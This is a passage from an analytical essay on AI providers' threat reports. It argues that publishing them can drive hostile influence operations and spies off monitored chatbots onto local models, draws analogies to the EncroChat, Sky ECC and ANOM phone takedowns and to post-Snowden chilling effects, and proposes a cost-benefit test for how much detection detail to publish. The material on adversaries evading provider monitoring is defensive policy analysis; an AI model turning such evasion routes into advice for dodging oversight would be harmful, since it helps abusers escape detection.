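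In an operation with hundreds of staff, a mistake can recur because one person hasn't heard the warning or is rushing to finish a report. New recruits could plausibly keep repeating old mistakes, but nobody outside these operations knows how often their staff leave. A provider could look for evidence by checking whether a returning operation's careless uploads come from people whose writing and habits it has seen before.

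A better-supported explanation is that the operators thought they had little to lose. The "Data Center Bandwagon" team carefully hid its accounts from Facebook, but then uploaded its methods to ChatGPT. If Facebook had removed an established persona, the team would have lost months of work and an audience. A ChatGPT account has no followers, and the team could try to open another if it was banned. Scammers behave similarly. After WhatsApp closed the groups in which one Cambodian gang recruited investors, the gang told its targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups, and carried on.

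But low stakes cannot be the whole explanation. A provider that reads a status report may expose a whole operation, not just one account. The operators' superiors presumably care about that, but they may not know how their staff write the reports.

It is also possible that careful adversaries learned the lesson long ago and investigators no longer see them.

### The missing operations

Suppose a provider can see 100 hostile operations, of which 50 are skilled and 50 are not. The skilled ones make up half of what it sees. After a public report, 25 of the skilled operations move to local models. The provider now sees 25 skilled and 50 unskilled operations, so the skilled share is

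25 ÷ (25 + 50) = 1/3.

All 100 operations are still running with the same people and the same abilities, but the provider now sees only a less skilled subset of them. An analyst might therefore wrongly conclude that adversaries are becoming less capable. The provider's investigators also look more successful, because unskilled operations are easier to catch.

A new classifier can also make adversaries look more dangerous by driving away casual offenders, which raises the average risk of the remaining accounts even if nobody has become more dangerous. This could have contributed to the rise in risk scores among the 832 hackers in Anthropic's data.

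A provider can partly correct for this by following known operations instead of comparing the number it catches each year. In the example, it would search for the websites and social media accounts of last year's 100 operations. If 98 were still posting but only 75 were still using its models, at least 23 had probably switched tools or gone back to writing by hand. OpenAI did this on a small scale with "A2Z", whose accounts remained visible on social networks after the operators had left ChatGPT.

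This method works for propagandists because they publish. It will miss spies who use ChatGPT only to write a report and never post anything. Some of these spies still make careless uploads, so not all of them have adapted, but the uploads can't be used to work out what share have not.

### EncroChat and Snowden

Criminals who used encrypted phones received a much harsher warning than any AI user has. EncroChat sold modified Android phones with encrypted messaging, mostly to privacy-minded customers, many of whom were drug traffickers. Police infiltrated the service in 2020 and copied messages for months (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, *A Real-World Law-Enforcement Hack*, 2026). By June 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests (Eurojust, *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests*, 2023).

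Many users reacted by switching to phones from a rival encrypted service, Sky ECC, where police were monitoring about 70,000 users by the following February (Eurojust, 2021). Criminals on Sky discussed cocaine shipments and planned robberies, and boasted about their violence (OCCRP, *The Crime Messenger*, 2024). The FBI was secretly running a third service, ANOM, as the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Diego later described. After the authorities closed Sky in March 2021, ANOM's active users rose from 3,000 to 9,000 (Space War, *What's the price today*, 2021).

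These users seem to have blamed the product rather than their habit of putting everything in writing. The "A2Z" operators similarly moved from one American AI company to another. But the phone evidence has the same selection problem, because police know most about people who moved to services the police had also penetrated. Anyone who chose a safer service or started meeting in person is missing from the count. Some gangs had also spread their risk by arranging shipments on ANOM and handling the money on Ciphr or Sky.

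Adversaries can move elsewhere most easily when alternatives are already open. When the FBI seized the drug market Silk Road in October 2013, six other online markets were operating, and many sellers already used them. *Online Black-Markets*, a study of these markets, describes how sellers preserved their reputations by keeping the same encryption signatures, which let customers recognise them. Investigators could presumably use those signatures to follow sellers too.

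Over longer periods, criminals do adapt. German investigators interviewed for *Same but different* said organised crime groups had moved from fairly open telephone calls to encrypted apps, and then to phones like EncroChat's. The groups took pride in knowing police methods. AI companies have published threat reports only since 2024, so it may be too early to expect the same change.

An AI user can switch models more easily than a drug trafficker can switch messaging services. A messaging service is useful only if the user's contacts have it too, and *Going dark* (2021) attributes WhatsApp's success to this effect. Encrypted phones were also expensive. A propagandist can change models in an afternoon without needing anyone else in the operation to agree. Police can break into a phone company's servers, but if the propagandist moves to a local model, no company handles the messages. AI companies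 therefore should not assume that displaced adversaries will keep turning up on services where somebody can read their messages.

Even a huge intelligence success may not reduce the harm much. British police expected the EncroChat arrests to make heroin and crack cocaine scarcer, but participants in *Covid-19 and child criminal exploitation in the UK* noticed no clear change in street prices or availability. One officer estimated that wholesale prices had risen by up to £10,000 a kilogram in some regions, though the pandemic had also disrupted smuggling.

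Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 provide evidence about how people other than adversaries respond. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency collected. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20 to 30% after the news, depending on which articles he included, and that the longer trend turned downward. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

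Nearly all of those readers were presumably innocent. Evidence about terrorists was more mixed. In 2014, the security company Recorded Future reported that al-Qaeda and its allies had released new encryption tools within months of the disclosures. Another company, Flashpoint, concluded that jihadists had already expected surveillance and that the disclosures had changed little. News of monitoring may frighten curious or worried people more than it affects adversaries, who already assume that someone is watching or don't much care. Threat reports don't include this harm, such as when someone stops asking a chatbot about a relative who frightens them.

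### When to publish, and how much

A provider can compare a report's benefits with the cases it may lose. Let *B* be the harm that others can prevent because the report is public, beyond what private sharing would have achieved. Let *n* be the number of similar cases the provider expects to find next year, *f* the share it will lose because adversaries read the report, and *v* the harm it prevents by finding one case. Publishing is worthwhile if

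*B* > *n* × *f* × *v*.

Suppose the provider expects 60 cases, each of which lets it prevent 5 units of harm, and a report would help outsiders prevent 30 units. The break-even loss is 30 ÷ (60 × 5), or 10% of the cases, so the provider should publish if it expects to lose fewer than six by publishing.

It can also apply the test to different versions of the report. In this example, an account of how investigators first noticed the adversary helps other adversaries much more than it helps outsiders.

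| Version | Harm outsiders prevent | Cases lost next year | Cost of lost cases | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private sharing only | 0 extra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public, without the method of detection | 24 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Public, with the method of detection | 30 | 9 | 45 | −15 |

The numbers are invented, but the comparison shows why companies need to consider how much detail to publish, as well as whether to publish at all. The extra detail in the last row prevents 6 more units of harm but adds 35.

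The hardest number to estimate is *f*. Adversaries who read the news can already know that AI companies read some uploads, so another report saying so should drive few of them away. Revealing a new detection method could drive away more, because nobody has had a chance to react to it. The test may overstate the harm of publishing because it treats a lost case as a complete loss, although an adversary who moves to a weaker or less convenient tool may do less harm there. But it also leaves out the harm to honest users who become afraid to ask for help.

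A provider could measure *f* better by varying the delay before publication. It could randomly choose half of its suitable cases to publish after one month, publish the rest after six, and count how many similar operations disappear in the meantime. It would need many cases to detect a small effect, and it should leave out any case in which a delay would endanger somebody. Even a rough measurement would be better than the guesses companies presumably use now.

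How long a company should wait before sharing a finding depends on the information. A web address that delivers malware may be useless to defenders within days, so the company should share it before publishing a report. The names of fake journalists stay useful for longer, because editors can check old articles. An analysis of how a police force organises its trolls may still be valuable a year later, when the investigators have finished with related accounts.

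A provider that keeps a case secret for too long also risks somebody else publishing it first, with the victims' names included. The FBI ended ANOM partly because many cases were ready for court, but that March a blogger had also claimed that the app was sending data to unknown servers. A provider should therefore set a publication date when it bans the accounts and require a written reason for each postponement.

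Deciding whether to publish is harder near an election. If a provider finds a foreign campaign two weeks before a vote, publishing may help voters recognise it, but a mistaken or exaggerated report could influence the result. The provider could give the evidence to election officials and the affected social networks immediately, and publish before the vote only if the campaign is reaching real people and an outside investigator has confirmed the main findings. If the campaign's videos have only a handful of views each, the report can wait, since publishing it would probably give the campaign its first real audience.
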